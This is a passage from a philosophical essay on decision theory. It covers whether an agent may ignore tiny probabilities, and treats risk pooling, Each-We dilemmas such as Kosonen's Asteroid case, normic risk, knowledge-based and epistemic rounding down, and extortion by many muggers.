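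Joyce's principle also counts against a driver who discounts the risk of today's trip, because she has no reason to believe that she would ignore it if she considered all her trips. Discounting also has a practical disadvantage. A discounter has to know about the rest of a series of bets before it can tell whether to ignore a risk, whereas an expected-utility maximiser who counts each dollar as one unit can value an independent bet by itself, because the bet is worth the same alone or in a series. The lack of information that Lundgren and Stefánsson complain about is therefore a greater problem for discounters than for expected utility theory.

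Pooling over time also requires an agent to keep to its plans. If the driver allows herself a total risk just below 1 in a million, she can leave her belt off for 499 miles. Once she has driven them safely, that danger is over, and she could allow herself another 499. To prevent this, she must be resolute, treating the allowance as used up and fastening her belt even when the risk still ahead is negligible on its own. Resolute choice turned out badly in Kosonen's game with a 49% chance of death, but here it is only a brief inconvenience.

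Zhao's argument for maximising expected value over a series of choices holds only if the series is long, the risks are independent, and no single decision has stakes that swamp all the others. Driving, crossing roads and insuring ships come close enough to meeting these conditions. Pascal's mugging does not, because the mugger's stakes swamp everything else in Pascal's life, and the threats of a thousand muggers who depend on the same magic are not independent. The argument therefore gives a discounter no reason to pay the mugger.

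### What is left to ignore

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* points out that an agent that pools everything can't ignore anything, because the probability that something happens is 1. Pooling only harms has the same problem, because a person is practically certain to suffer at least one harm in a lifetime. The mugger's threat would be pooled with minor harms such as stubbed toes, and so would pass the test.

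The officials who first wanted de minimis thresholds hoped to save work, and wide pooling largely defeats that purpose. Adler argues that saving work is the only good reason to have such thresholds. An ideal official would calculate a policy's expected welfare, weighting each outcome by its probability. As an outcome becomes less likely, its weight falls in proportion and never suddenly drops to zero. Adler finds no better basis for a threshold in theories of individual rights. Somebody who plays Russian roulette on another person for thrills, with a bomb that has a 1-in-10-million chance of exploding, seems to wrong the victim if it explodes.

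Real officials have to leave things out, since no human brain could hold even one complete possible history of the world. A threshold can make their task manageable, but Adler warns that it may seriously distort their estimates if the ignored outcomes have a substantial total probability and differ in value from the rest. Officials also cannot check each shortcut against the full calculation, because a proper comparison would take more work than the full calculation alone. Lundgren and Stefánsson add that a threshold applied to the whole population over time would not reduce the work at all.

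Philosophers such as Monton want to prevent fanaticism, not to save work. Pooling risks widely can still serve this purpose if the agent sorts harms by how bad they are. Under tail discounting applied to a whole life, the agent ranks its possible lives from worst to best and ignores the worst millionth. Death on the road, with a lifetime probability of 1 in 1,000, is far too likely to be ignored. The agent ignores a fate only if the total probability of all fates at least as bad is below 1 in a million. Bostrom's mugger could threaten such a fate, and even if the agent met a million independent muggers like him in one lifetime, the probability that any of them carried out the threat would be only 1 in 10 billion. But the agent has no protection if it already gives equally bad fates a probability above t, because any probability the mugger adds then counts in full, as in the earlier case with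 a 1% background risk.

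## What if the threats fall on different agents?

A group can come to harm even if each agent in it adds up all the risks in its own life. Suppose a million people each receive one threatening letter in their lives. Each threat independently has a 1-in-2-million chance of leading to an attack that would cost the victim $100,000. If t is 1 in a million, each person can ignore the letter, and pooling makes no difference because nobody has a second threat to add. But there is a 39% chance that at least one person is attacked.

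Suppose each of them could prevent the attack with a lock that costs 1 cent. The expected loss from a letter is 5 cents, so an expected-utility maximiser would buy the lock, but a discounter would not. Together, a million discounters save $10,000 but accept an expected loss of $50,000. An official who chose for all of them and compared the 39% with t would buy the locks, even though none of the million would buy one by their own standards.

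### Better for each person, worse overall

The official's choice conflicts with Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that if one prospect is better than another for every person, it is better overall. "Ex ante" means before anyone knows how things will turn out. Kosonen argues that discounters have to give up this principle, using a case called Celebratory Gunfire. Someone fires into the air above a crowd, and everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement. The chance that the falling bullet hits any particular person is negligible, but it will probably hit someone.

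One bullet hits at most one person, so the individual chances of injury add up. At Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, a crowd of a little over 9,000 is enough for a 90% chance that someone is injured, even though each person ignores their own risk. With that risk ignored, the excitement makes the shot better than no shot for each person, but it is plainly worse overall. A discounter who kept Ex Ante Pareto would have to approve of the shot, and Kosonen points out that the same reasoning would permit arbitrarily severe harms for almost no benefit. An expected-utility maximiser avoids the conflict, because a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious wound makes the shot bad for each person.

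Kosonen still allows people to act on what is good for particular individuals when looking after themselves, family or friends. A mother in the crowd could therefore welcome the shot for her child's sake, while the official responsible for the crowd should forbid it. Kosonen accepts this discrepancy as a drawback of discounting.

Rejecting Ex Ante Pareto also blocks an argument for the Repugnant Conclusion in population ethics, which is that, for any number of people with great lives, a large enough number of people with lives barely worth living would be better. Jacob Nebel argued for it from the premise that a guaranteed life barely worth living is better for a person than a tiny chance of a great one. If that holds for everyone who might exist, Ex Ante Pareto implies that giving them all lives barely worth living is better than giving a few of them great lives. In *Discounting Small Probabilities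 Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* (2021), Kosonen accepts the premise but rejects Ex Ante Pareto, because each possible person's chance of a great life is small enough to ignore even though somebody is certain to get one.

In *Superiority Discounting Implies the Preposterous Conclusion*, Barrington (2022) replies that this combination of views has worse results than the one it avoids. An agent who ranks some number of great lives above any number of mediocre ones, and ignores improbable states, can prefer near-certain hell to near-certain heaven if the heaven and the hell are spread across a million states, each with a probability just below the threshold. Barrington concedes that an agent who considered the total probability of a great life would avoid this preference. The objection therefore seems to be another case of the individuation problem, and discounters who have solved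 that problem can still reject Ex Ante Pareto.

### Each-We dilemmas

In Celebratory Gunfire, one person chooses for everybody. The problem is harder when many people choose separately. Parfit used the term "Each-We dilemma" for a case in which each agent does better by a theory's standard but all of them together do worse by it. Kosonen uses a case called Asteroid to show that discounting leads to such dilemmas.

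In a hypothetical case, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless somebody stops it. There are many defence systems, each with a different operator and (unrealistically) a tiny chance of success. If enough operators try, one of them will probably succeed. Trying has a small downside. For a single operator, there are three possible states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
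| Try | Collision, small cost | No collision, small cost | No collision, small cost |
| Do nothing | Collision | Collision | No collision |

The operator makes a difference only in state 2. If the probability of that state is below t, the operator ignores it. In the other two states, doing nothing is better because it avoids the cost. Every operator reasons this way, so none of them acts and the asteroid hits.

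Suppose there are ten million systems, each with an independent 1-in-2-million chance of success. If all the operators try, the chance of stopping the asteroid is 99.3%. But no operator has a reason to try, whatever the others do. If nobody else tries, the probability of state 2 is 1 in 2 million. If everybody else tries, it falls to about 1 in 300 million, because the operator's shot matters only if all the others miss.

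The case resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each gain by betraying the other but both end up worse off if both do so. But the suspects have conflicting interests, whereas the operators may all be perfectly altruistic and want the same thing. The usual solution to such problems is to appeal to expected benefits. A single vote rarely decides an election, but when it does, it affects millions of people, so voting may be worthwhile. A discounter can't use this argument if the chance of deciding the election is below t.

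The table applies to an agent that ignores improbable states. For agents that ignore improbable outcomes, Kosonen describes a version with many asteroids. Each asteroid has a tiny chance of hitting the Earth, but at least one probably will. Each defence system can target only one asteroid. An operator who considers the chance that its own asteroid will hit will ignore that asteroid, and so will every other operator with theirs.

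Tail discounting can escape both versions because it ranks final outcomes regardless of their cause. If the Earth has a 1% chance of surviving whatever an operator does, and a far higher chance of a collision, both probabilities are well above t. The operator therefore gives full weight to a 1 in 2 million increase in the chance of survival, and makes the attempt. But the same feature made a tail discounter pay the mugger when it already faced a serious risk. Discounters who avoid paying by considering only the difference they make, as Barrett does, still face the dilemma.

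### Collective Difference-Making

As a remedy, Kosonen proposes Collective Difference-Making, under which an agent should take other people's choices into account and ask whether the group has a non-negligible probability of making a difference. One way is to lower the threshold until no Each-We dilemma arises. Another is for each agent to reason as if it faced everybody's choices itself, one after another, and to stop discounting if their joint probability reaches t. This extends what Smith and Monton say about one agent's similar choices to a whole population. As before, it matters whether the chances are independent.

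The proposal matters to Kosonen because of an argument against longtermism, the view that what matters most about our acts is their effect on the far future. The argument is that no individual has more than a negligible chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. By estimates Kosonen takes from Greaves and MacAskill, donating $10,000 to AI safety lowers the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe in the next century by 1 in 10 billion, which is 10,000 times smaller than a threshold of 1 in a million. But $1 billion would lower it by 1 in 100,000, ten times the threshold. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen concludes that the argument fails whether or not agents should consider what the group can do. If they should, the donation counts. If they shouldn't, Each-We dilemmas make discounting much less plausible.

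That leaves open why an agent should care about what the group can do. One answer, which Kosonen takes from the philosopher Alexander Dietz, is that groups have reasons of their own. On this view, the operators as a group have a reason to stop the asteroid, even if they have never coordinated and never will, and each has a reason to do its part. But it is hard to explain how the group's reason gives each operator a reason. A reader of *Summary*, an online digest of Kosonen's paper, objects that someone who judges acts only by people's welfare should compare the results of the available options. No operator can make everybody try. To give weight to what would happen if they all did, an operator seems to need a reason that isn't about welfare.

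Julia Nefsky tries to find such a reason in the act itself. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a Clinton voter who sees her vote as real progress towards a Clinton victory but doesn't suppose it will make the difference. Nefsky thinks the voter is getting something right. As Kosonen summarises the theory, an act can help to bring about an outcome if it is still open whether the outcome will occur and whether enough people will act in the same way, and if the outcome may depend on whether enough of them do.

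The operators seem to meet these conditions, but Nefsky may not want to include them. In an earlier article, she remarked that a case in which each person has a tiny chance of triggering the result, whatever the others do, doesn't seem to be a case of collective harm. This seems right, because an operator who misses contributes nothing to the shot that hits, whereas each vote adds to a total. Fanciullo argues in *What is the point of helping?* that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in some cases, and that any reason to act when one can't make a difference must be different from the one Nefsky proposes. Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, requires that the individual can raise the probability of the outcome "to an appropriate extent". A discounter who treats an increase of 1 in 2 million as no increase could hardly meet that condition.

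Rule-consequentialism gives a more direct answer. It tells agents to follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences, and a rule of trying to stop asteroids is clearly better than a rule of leaving it to others. The reader of *Summary* replies that nobody chooses which rules everyone else follows, and that acting as if one did may lead to worse results by one's own standards. The reader also mentions Joseph Mendola's argument that if aliens severely punished everyone who followed a certain theory, general acceptance of it would be disastrous, however good the theory was. Even consequentialism could fail this test, so requiring theories to pass it may be too strict, though the reader allows that passing it in more situations might still count in a theory's favour.

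Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the best expected results given that the agent chooses it, whether or not the act causes those results, while causal decision theory counts only the results the act causes. An operator can follow evidential decision theory without caring about rules or groups as such. If the operators are alike, one operator's decision to try is evidence that others will decide the same way. Kosonen adds that this evidence must be strong enough.

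How strong the correlation must be depends on the case. Suppose an operator expects nobody else to try, but its own decision to try would be a sure sign that two others will as well. The joint chance of success is then 1.5 in a million, which exceeds t. The donor needs a much stronger correlation, because the decision to give $10,000 would have to be evidence of about 10,000 donations of that size. The reader of *Summary* doubts that such correlations make enough difference unless they extend to similar agents across a vast multiverse. That doubt seems reasonable for donations. Evidential decision theory also doesn't help the million people with one letter each if they care only about their own property, because learning that other people are buying locks gives none of them a reason to spend a cent.

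### Who belongs to the group?

Anyone who accepts Collective Difference-Making has to say which agents to include. Kosonen asks about small children, animals, intelligent aliens and AI. An evidential decision theorist can count others in proportion to their similarity to the agent. Another suggestion is to count only those who share a collective endeavour with the agent, which would exclude aliens with whom we have no contact. But an agent may end up in an Each-We dilemma with any group it leaves out. If it considers only people alive now, for example, that group could be future generations.

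Even if we settled which agents to count, nobody would know how many choices with tiny probabilities they face. Kosonen notes that many other theories also require knowledge that nobody has, but suspects that the problem may be worse here. Suppose an agent thinks there is a tiny probability that countless others face such choices. If it ignores that possibility, it treats the group as small, which justifies ignoring the possibility. If it takes the possibility into account, it treats the group as large, which justifies taking it into account. The theory gives no reason to prefer either policy. Kosonen also leaves open whether the others must stop ignoring tiny probabilities too, whether their choices must resemble the agent's, and what to do when people assign different probabilities to the same event.

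### Distant planets

Collective Difference-Making also violates separability, the principle that the ranking of two options should not depend on what happens in distant places that neither option affects. Kosonen's Asteroid 2 shows why a discounter might have to violate it. Many planets each have one asteroid approaching and one defence system, which again has a tiny chance of success and a small cost. If the inhabitants of each planet ignore the other planets, none of them uses its defence system and every planet is lost, whereas at least one planet would probably survive if they all used theirs.

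With ten million planets and the same odds as before, the chance that at least one survives is 99.3%, and on average five do. Under Collective Difference-Making, the inhabitants of each planet should therefore try to stop their asteroid. But if theirs were the only planet in danger, they should not try. Their asteroid, defence system and chance of success are the same in both cases, so under this principle what they should do depends on whether other planets are in danger, even ones they may never hear of and cannot help.

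Including more agents prevents more dilemmas but makes such violations more common. It may also leave the agent with very few small probabilities it can ignore. The Earth has too few people for the probabilities of independent threats like that of Bostrom's mugger to add up to 1 in a million, but a large universe could easily contain enough agents with muggers of their own.

Discounters can reply that their rivals violate separability too. Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory which avoids fanaticism without cyclic preferences makes choices depend on what happens in distant places. If utility is bounded, enough good in remote galaxies long ago could bring the universe so close to the upper limit that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would have only trivial value. Tail discounting has a similar problem even for a single agent. Suppose a million good lives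 will exist in another galaxy with a probability of exactly 1 in a million, whatever the agent does. The agent has two options.

| | Distant lives exist (1 in a million) | Distant lives don't exist, first case (1 in 10¹⁸) | Distant lives don't exist, all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option B creates | Nothing | 1 million lives | Nothing |
| Option C creates | 10¹⁸ lives | Nothing | Nothing |

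Option C offers a trillion times as many new lives as B, with a trillion times the probability. But an agent that ignores the best millionth of the possibilities ignores everything C adds. B raises the total probability of a million lives to slightly above the threshold, so the agent chooses B. If the other galaxy were empty, the probability of B's lives would be far below the threshold, and the agent would choose C.

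Fanatics face a problem too. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) finds Beckstead and Thomas's case unpersuasive as an argument for fanaticism. As Kosonen reports, Russell showed that separability conflicts with stochastic dominance if a large enough gain far away can always make up for a loss nearby, and vice versa. The gambles Leftie and Rightie illustrate the conflict.

This defence works better against bounded utility than against fanaticism. Kosonen notes that stochastic dominance and separability are compatible for gambles with finitely many outcomes, so fanatics need to violate separability only in cases with infinitely many, like the St Petersburg game. Discounters violate it even in Asteroid 2, where each planet either survives or does not. Russell thinks that whatever justifies separability for simple gambles would probably justify it for all gambles, so the fanatic's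 violations would be hard to excuse too. But small risks shared by many people are common, while a person could go through life without facing a gamble with infinitely many outcomes.

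## Would a test other than probability handle many threats better?

An agent that pools risks has to decide which ones to include, over what period and with which other agents. It faces these choices because probabilities add up, so risks that each fall below a threshold can together exceed it. Some philosophers propose other tests for what to ignore, such as how abnormal a harm would be or whether the agent knows that it won't happen. Such a test would make pooling unnecessary if an agent that may ignore each of several threats may always ignore them all together.

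### The lottery paradox

A probability threshold doesn't have this property. The philosopher Henry Kyburg explained why in 1961 with a puzzle now called the lottery paradox. Suppose a fair lottery has a million tickets, exactly one of which will win, and that people may believe anything with a probability above 99.9%. They may then believe of each ticket that it will lose. If they may also combine these beliefs, they may conclude that no ticket will win, though they know that one will.

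Threats can lead to the same contradiction. Suppose the publisher learns that exactly one of her two million letter-writers will attack if she releases the book, but has no idea which. Each has a 1-in-2-million chance of being the attacker, which is half the threshold t of 1 in a million. She may therefore ignore every one of them, even though an attack is certain if she releases the book.

Martin Smith, a different philosopher from the Smith who defended probability discounting in 2014, gives an example in which he wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 houses like his has asbestos in the walls. Half of these have blue asbestos and half have brown, which is equally harmful, so the probability of each kind is 1 in 20,000. With a threshold of 1 in 15,000, he may ignore the risk of each kind considered separately, but not the overall risk of asbestos.

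Smith considers Lee-Stronach's suggestion that an agent should ignore an outcome only if it is far less probable than some other outcome. This rule stops an agent from ignoring everything when a gamble has millions of equally likely results. It would not help the publisher if the threats were independent, as they were originally. For each letter-writer, the outcome in which only they attack would then be a two-millionth as probable as the outcome in which nobody attacks.

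### Ignoring what would need explaining

Smith would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache, ignoring the chance of killing somebody on the way. He would not get the painkillers by entering an innocent person in a "death lottery", in which someone draws a ticket from a barrel and kills the person if the ticket is marked. He would refuse even if the barrel held so many tickets that the drive was more likely to kill someone. No probability threshold allows an agent to ignore the drive's risk but not the lottery's smaller one.

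For Smith, the difference is that a fatal accident would need a special explanation, such as the brakes failing or the driver losing consciousness. Drawing the marked ticket would not, because it could come up as easily as any other. Smith calls an outcome abnormal if it would need such an explanation, and says that it carries a low "normic" risk. Outcomes can be abnormal without being rare, and vice versa. A bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes takes longer only if something interferes, such as a breakdown, whereas a poker player who gets an unusually good hand has merely been lucky.

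In the formal theory, every proposition has a degree of abnormality, ab, which is either infinite or a whole number from 0 upwards. The more explanation the proposition would need if it were true, given the agent's evidence, the higher the degree. The degrees follow three rules:

- ab(W) = 0, where W is a proposition that is true whatever happens.
- ab(∅) = ∞, where ∅ is a contradiction.
- ab(X or Y) is the smaller of ab(X) and ab(Y).

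Smith's reason for the third rule is that explaining why "X or Y" is true means explaining X or explaining Y, so it takes only as much explanation as the easier of the two. The abnormality of an outcome O, given an act A, is the additional explanation that O needs beyond what A needs:

ab(O | A) = ab(O and A) − ab(A)

The agent chooses a threshold, k, and ignores every outcome whose abnormality is greater than k. It then maximises expected utility over the remaining outcomes, using their ordinary probabilities.

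Under the third rule, "at least one of these threats comes true" is as abnormal as the least abnormal threat on the list. If three threats have degrees 4, 6 and 9, the degree of "at least one comes true" is 4. With k at 3, the agent may ignore each threat separately and all three together. The same holds for a list of any length, because if every degree on it is above k, so is the smallest. So nobody can divide a risk that counts into smaller risks that all don't count. If asbestos is normal enough to count, at least one kind of asbestos must be too.

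The lottery paradox does not arise either. One ticket has to win, so "ticket 1 wins, or ticket 2 wins, or …" has degree 0. By the third rule, at least one ticket has degree 0, and since all the tickets are equally normal, they all have degree 0. An agent is therefore not permitted to ignore any of them, however many there are. The same applies to the publisher who knows that exactly one of her letter-writers will attack, if she has no reason to regard one attack as more normal than another.

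How finely the agent divides the outcomes can still make some difference. If a harm could happen in a normal way or a bizarre way, an agent that lists the two separately may ignore the bizarre one. Smith proves that every decision has a level of detail beyond which dividing the outcomes further changes nothing.

### A roof on twenty supports

The third rule has a drawback, which Smith illustrates with a building damaged by an earthquake. Twenty supports hold up the roof, which will collapse if any one fails. Engineers have tested each support carefully, so a failure would be improbable and abnormal. If each had an independent 3% chance of failing, the roof would have a 46% chance of collapsing. But a collapse is no more abnormal than the failure of a single support, so the rule might allow somebody thinking of moving in to ignore the risk of collapse.

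The publisher could be in the same position. Suppose investigators have questioned all two million letter-writers and cleared every one, with a 1-in-2-million chance of being wrong about each. An attack by any particular person would then need a special explanation, such as a skilful lie. If this makes each attack abnormal enough to ignore, the publisher may ignore them all, even though there is a 63% chance that at least one will occur.

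No other test could avoid this result and keep the advantage. Suppose an agent may ignore each of two million independent threats, and may ignore threats together if it may ignore them separately. Then it may ignore a 63% chance of harm. To avoid this, it must either pool the threats or ignore none of them.

Grouping voyages together also no longer protects the agent from the shipping firm if the firm has inspected every ship and an explosion would be abnormal enough for the agent to ignore. The firm then doesn't need to make its offers one at a time, because the agent may accept a single contract covering all two million voyages for $2 million.

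Smith leaves the problem of the roof open. A stricter k would make the collapse count, but Smith admits that choosing one just for such cases would look ad hoc. He adds that naive discounting does no better, because an agent can always divide the collapse into many outcomes that are each too improbable to count. For the same reason, it would not help to ignore only outcomes that are both abnormal and improbable. Smith's reply does not work against tail discounting, which counts the collapse however finely the agent describes it. An agent could combine the two ideas by ignoring abnormal outcomes only while their total probability stays below t. It would then take the roof seriously, but it would again be pooling the probabilities of different outcomes.

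Smith treats probability and abnormality as legitimate measures of risk. According to *Three conceptions of risk*, nobody has yet defended normic risk as the only kind, and its supporters concede that it can't do everything people need a notion of risk to do. Smith also permits an agent to set the theory aside and maximise ordinary expected utility. The tenant may therefore worry about the roof, but it is hard to accept that ignoring the roof would be equally rational.

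### Lundgren and Stefánsson's objections

Lundgren and Stefánsson, who posed the dilemma about local and global probability thresholds, have also criticised the normic version. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers three objections.

The first objection is that the theory violates statewise dominance, as naive discounting does. Suppose two paints for a playground are identical except that one would cause cancer in children with some extremely abnormal genetic condition. An agent that ignores this possibility regards the paints as equally good. Smith replies that an agent entitled to ignore the possibility is entitled to be indifferent, but also offers the same tiebreaker as lexical discounting. With the tiebreaker, the agent buys the safer paint if the two cost the same, but not if the safer one costs even a cent more.

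Second, Lundgren and Stefánsson object that the theory allows people to ignore risks they could easily reduce. For example, diabetes, Addison's disease and hypothyroidism are abnormal conditions of the body, but all have effective treatments. Smith answers that abnormality depends on the evidence. If a patient had the symptoms without the disease, the symptoms would need some other explanation, so a doctor who has seen them is not permitted to ignore the disease. Lyme disease, however, may cause no symptoms at first. Smith imagines booking a trip abroad and wondering whether he has early Lyme disease, though he feels well and knows of no tick bite. He thinks he is permitted to ignore the possibility.

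That seems right for one disease. But by the third rule, someone without symptoms who may ignore each of a thousand hidden diseases may also ignore all thousand together. That person would then have no reason to pay for a check-up that could detect any of them. Smith's reply does not address this.

The third objection is that the theory seems to let people ignore the worst cases when those cases are abnormal. For example, some building materials release radon, a radioactive gas, usually in tiny amounts, and the abnormally high levels are the most dangerous. Smith denies that high levels are abnormal in the relevant sense if the agent knows only that the average is low. A low average does not by itself mean that an unusually high reading needs a special explanation. If inspectors had tested the materials thoroughly and found them safe, a high level would need one, and the theory might then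 let the agent ignore that possibility.

Smith agrees with Lundgren and Stefánsson that the theory sometimes lets agents ignore extremely severe outcomes, but he thinks it should let them. He borrows an example from Balfour in which a shopper chooses between two grocery shops. The road to the closer, cheaper shop passes nearer to diplomatic buildings, so driving there carries a slightly higher chance of hitting an envoy's car, wrecking urgent negotiations and starting a nuclear war. A shopper who took this into account might drive to the other shop instead.

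### What the agent knows

Another approach is to ignore whatever the agent knows won't happen. Kosonen (2025) calls this knowledge-based discounting in *Expected Value Fanaticism*. The agent first conditionalises on its knowledge, so that it considers only possibilities consistent with what it knows, and then maximises expected utility. Hong has explored the approach as a response to the St Petersburg game, and Kosonen and Tomi Francis have written about ignoring outlandish possibilities. If Pascal knows that the mugger has no magic powers, the mugger's promise is worth nothing to him, however many happy days it includes. Kosonen notes that the approach avoids fanaticism only if the agent knows that the improbable outcomes won't occur.

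Philosophers disagree about whether someone who knows each claim on a long list also knows that all of them are true. Many accept that people can extend their knowledge by deduction. If the publisher knows that the first letter-writer won't attack, that the second won't, and so on, she could deduce that nobody will, and so would know it. But she could hardly know this if there was a 63% chance of an attack.

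It doesn't help a knowledge-based discounter to deny that knowing of each letter-writer that they won't attack means knowing that none will. The publisher conditionalises on everything she knows at once. If she knows two million facts about who won't attack, and these cover every letter-writer, this rules out every possible attack even if she doesn't know the general conclusion. She can take the danger seriously only if, for at least some letter-writers, she doesn't know that they won't attack.

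This is plausible, because people generally deny knowing that a lottery ticket will lose before the draw. But suppose she could know that a letter was harmless if it were the only one she had received. She would then lose that knowledge by receiving the other letters, even though they made the first no more dangerous. Her knowledge would depend on how many threats she considered together, so she would again have to decide which ones to pool.

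Some philosophers hold that knowledge depends on the stakes, since a person who knows what they had for breakfast would still refuse to bet on it at a billion to one. This might explain why the publisher can't rely on her judgement of each letter when so much damage is possible. But it would also let the mugger take away Pascal's knowledge by naming a larger number.

### Rounding down only where evidence is poor

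Hayley Clatterbuck's *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, written for Rethink Priorities, distinguishes two sources of small probabilities. Some are known chances, as when a person bets on a fair roulette wheel. Others reflect ignorance of what the world is like. If a gambler thinks there is an even chance that a casino's wheel is fair and an even chance that it always lands on black, the probability of red is about 24%, although the wheel's actual chance of landing on red is either just under half or zero. Clatterbuck defends rounding down to zero only for small probabilities that reflect ignorance, and leaves open whether an agent should ever ignore a small known chance.

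On this argument, evidence about a mugger is coarse, like a ruler marked only in centimetres, which can show that a board is between 10 and 11 cm wide but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Suppose a mugger promises $1 billion for a wallet containing $1. Keeping the wallet might still be better, in case a second mugger offers $2 billion for it. The choice could depend on whether the probability of a second mugger is above or below 1 in 2 billion, and nobody has evidence precise enough to tell.

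Rethink Priorities considers four objections to rounding down, two of which concern arbitrariness. One is that there seems to be no reason to choose one threshold over another. The other is that there seems to be no reason for the principles of rational choice to change when a probability crosses the threshold. Clatterbuck replies that the precision of the evidence sets the threshold, and that the principles stay the same but the agent can no longer follow them. Some arbitrariness remains, since the agent must still decide how much uncertainty is enough to justify rounding down.

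Another objection, familiar from the clinician's two doses of vaccine, is that an agent that treats two small probabilities as zero can't choose sensibly between them. Clatterbuck answers that rounding down means treating a probability as zero for one decision, as a physicist may assume that a surface has no friction. The agent can restore the two probabilities when it has to compare them.

The remaining objection is that rounding down leads agents to ignore important outcomes. In Richard Chappell's version of the asteroid case, a billion missiles each have an independent 1-in-a-billion chance of success. Because these chances are known, the epistemic defence gives no reason to ignore them. Clatterbuck finds it harder to say what an agent should do if its evidence shows only that a missile's chance lies between 0 and 1 in 900 million. She suggests the agent should then choose a high figure,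 because wasting a missile is much less serious than losing the Earth. Rounding down is more reasonable when errors in either direction could be equally serious, for instance when terrorists might steal the missile and steer the asteroid towards the Earth.

Suppose a billion people threaten an agent, and the chance that each will carry out the threat is somewhere between 0 and 1 in 900 million. The agent can't tell from its evidence whether any given one of these chances is above zero. But if the threats are independent, the chance that at least one will be carried out could be anything from 0 to 67%, and there is no good reason to round that down to zero. So an agent that is justified in ignoring each threat for lack of evidence is not always justified in ignoring them all. Ignoring them all is safer if they all depend on the same doubtful hypothesis.

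### A threshold that depends on the context

*In Defense of Timidity* keeps probability as the test but lets the threshold move within a range. The essay compares "tiny probability" to "tall", because six feet is tall in the general population but short among professional basketball players. In its example, the usual threshold is 1 in a trillion, but the agent may move it anywhere between 1 in a billion and 1 in a quadrillion. The agent never ignores a probability above that range and always ignores one below it.

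Within the range, the agent adjusts the threshold according to three rules. It may count a prospect whose probability is below the usual threshold if the alternative above the threshold has a much smaller expected value. It may treat two prospects alike if they have similar payoffs and almost the same probability. It should ignore negligible payoffs. Together, the rules prevent the agent from preferring a chance to avoid a mosquito bite to a very slightly smaller chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives.

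None of the rules mentions how many other risks the agent faces. The essay assumes tail discounting, which automatically pools threats to a single choice, and it treats the number of trials as part of the context. But it doesn't say how much the threshold should change when similar choices recur.

The first rule gives some protection against the shipping firm. Suppose the usual threshold is 1 in a million and the range runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million. Each voyage has a 1-in-2-million chance of an explosion, which is within the range, and the expected cost of that risk far exceeds the $1 payment. The agent may therefore lower the threshold and refuse. But the firm could divide each voyage into twenty equally risky legs and offer five cents for each. Each leg would have a 1-in-40-million chance of an explosion, which is below the range, so the agent would ignore it.

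### A random device and a magician

Kaczmarek compares two offers. In the first, a shifty man asks for pocket change and promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. In the second, a warlord promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would refuse the first and accept the second even if both had the same expected value, in which case an expected-utility maximiser should treat them alike.

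His explanation is that magic would overturn his understanding of the world, whereas snow in Los Angeles would only be unusual weather. He first considers letting agents ignore any possibility far enough from their best model of the world, but finds that this can go badly wrong when they are unsure which model is right. In one example, an agent has 49% confidence in each of two models and 2% in a third, and each model favours a different event. Under each of the first two models, the other's event is far-fetched, while the third model's event is only moderately so. The third event therefore has the lowest average distance from the models, so the agent ignores both of the likely events and treats the one with a 2% probability as certain.

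Kaczmarek therefore lets an agent ignore an outcome only if it requires models that together have a tiny share of the agent's confidence. The agent could still ignore any number of muggers who depend on the same magic. But it might not be allowed to ignore muggers who each rely on a different absurd hypothesis, because its confidence in those hypotheses would add up.

The contrast also applies to threats. Suppose one man has a machine that publicly draws a whole number from 1 to 2 million, and he will burn down the agent's house if it draws 1 and the agent hasn't paid. Another man threatens to burn the house down by magic. As with the earlier muggers, magic has a probability of 1 in 1.5 million and his threat has a probability of 1 in 2 million, the same as the chance that the machine draws 1. The table also shows the results for two million such men, either with independent machines or all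 relying on the same magic. The range is again 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million.

| Test | One machine | Two million machines | One magician | Two million magicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each threat | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore |
| Pooled probability | Ignore | Count | Ignore | Ignore |
| Abnormality | Count | Count | May ignore | May ignore |
| Knowledge | Count, if nobody can know the result of a draw | Count, on the same condition | Ignore, if the agent knows there is no magic | Ignore, on the same condition |
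| Quality of evidence | Count | Count | May ignore | May ignore |
| Range threshold | Depends on the stakes | Count | Depends on the stakes | Depends on the stakes |

An agent that counts the machine would still pay little, since the expected loss on a $300,000 house is 15 cents. The man also can't raise the stakes indefinitely. Kaczmarek points out that people's understanding of the world limits what they can believe one person is able to do, and a mugger who goes beyond that limit has to appeal to something outlandish. An agent could therefore take known odds seriously, however small, and still have a defence against the mugger's enormous numbers.

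The publisher's letter-writers are neither magicians nor machines, so whether she may ignore them depends on what she knows about them. If she knows only that one such letter in two million leads to an attack, Smith's reply about radon suggests that an attack would not be abnormal, and she should take even a single letter into account. If investigators have cleared each writer individually, she may be able to ignore all two million, even though the chance of an attack is 63% in both cases.

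## Does judging threats together make the agent easier to extort?

An agent that judges each threat separately and ignores it never pays anyone, though it may come to harm. An agent that pools threats loses this advantage, because once it takes a group of them seriously, it has a reason to pay some of the people making them. Writers on discounting have mostly considered one mugger at a time, but what an agent loses by facing several follows from the discounting rules themselves.

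### Paying all but two

Suppose n muggers each demand $10 from an agent whose threshold t is 1 in a million. Each mugger withdraws his threat if he is paid. Otherwise, he has a 1-in-2-million chance of causing a loss of H, independently of the others. Losses add up, each dollar is worth one unit of utility, and the agent may pay any number of the muggers.

The agent refuses one or two muggers, because their combined probability of harm is below t. Three muggers raise it to 1.5 in a million, which the agent can't ignore. It only needs to pay one of them, because the other two threats are then negligible again. With four muggers it pays two, and with n muggers it pays n − 2.

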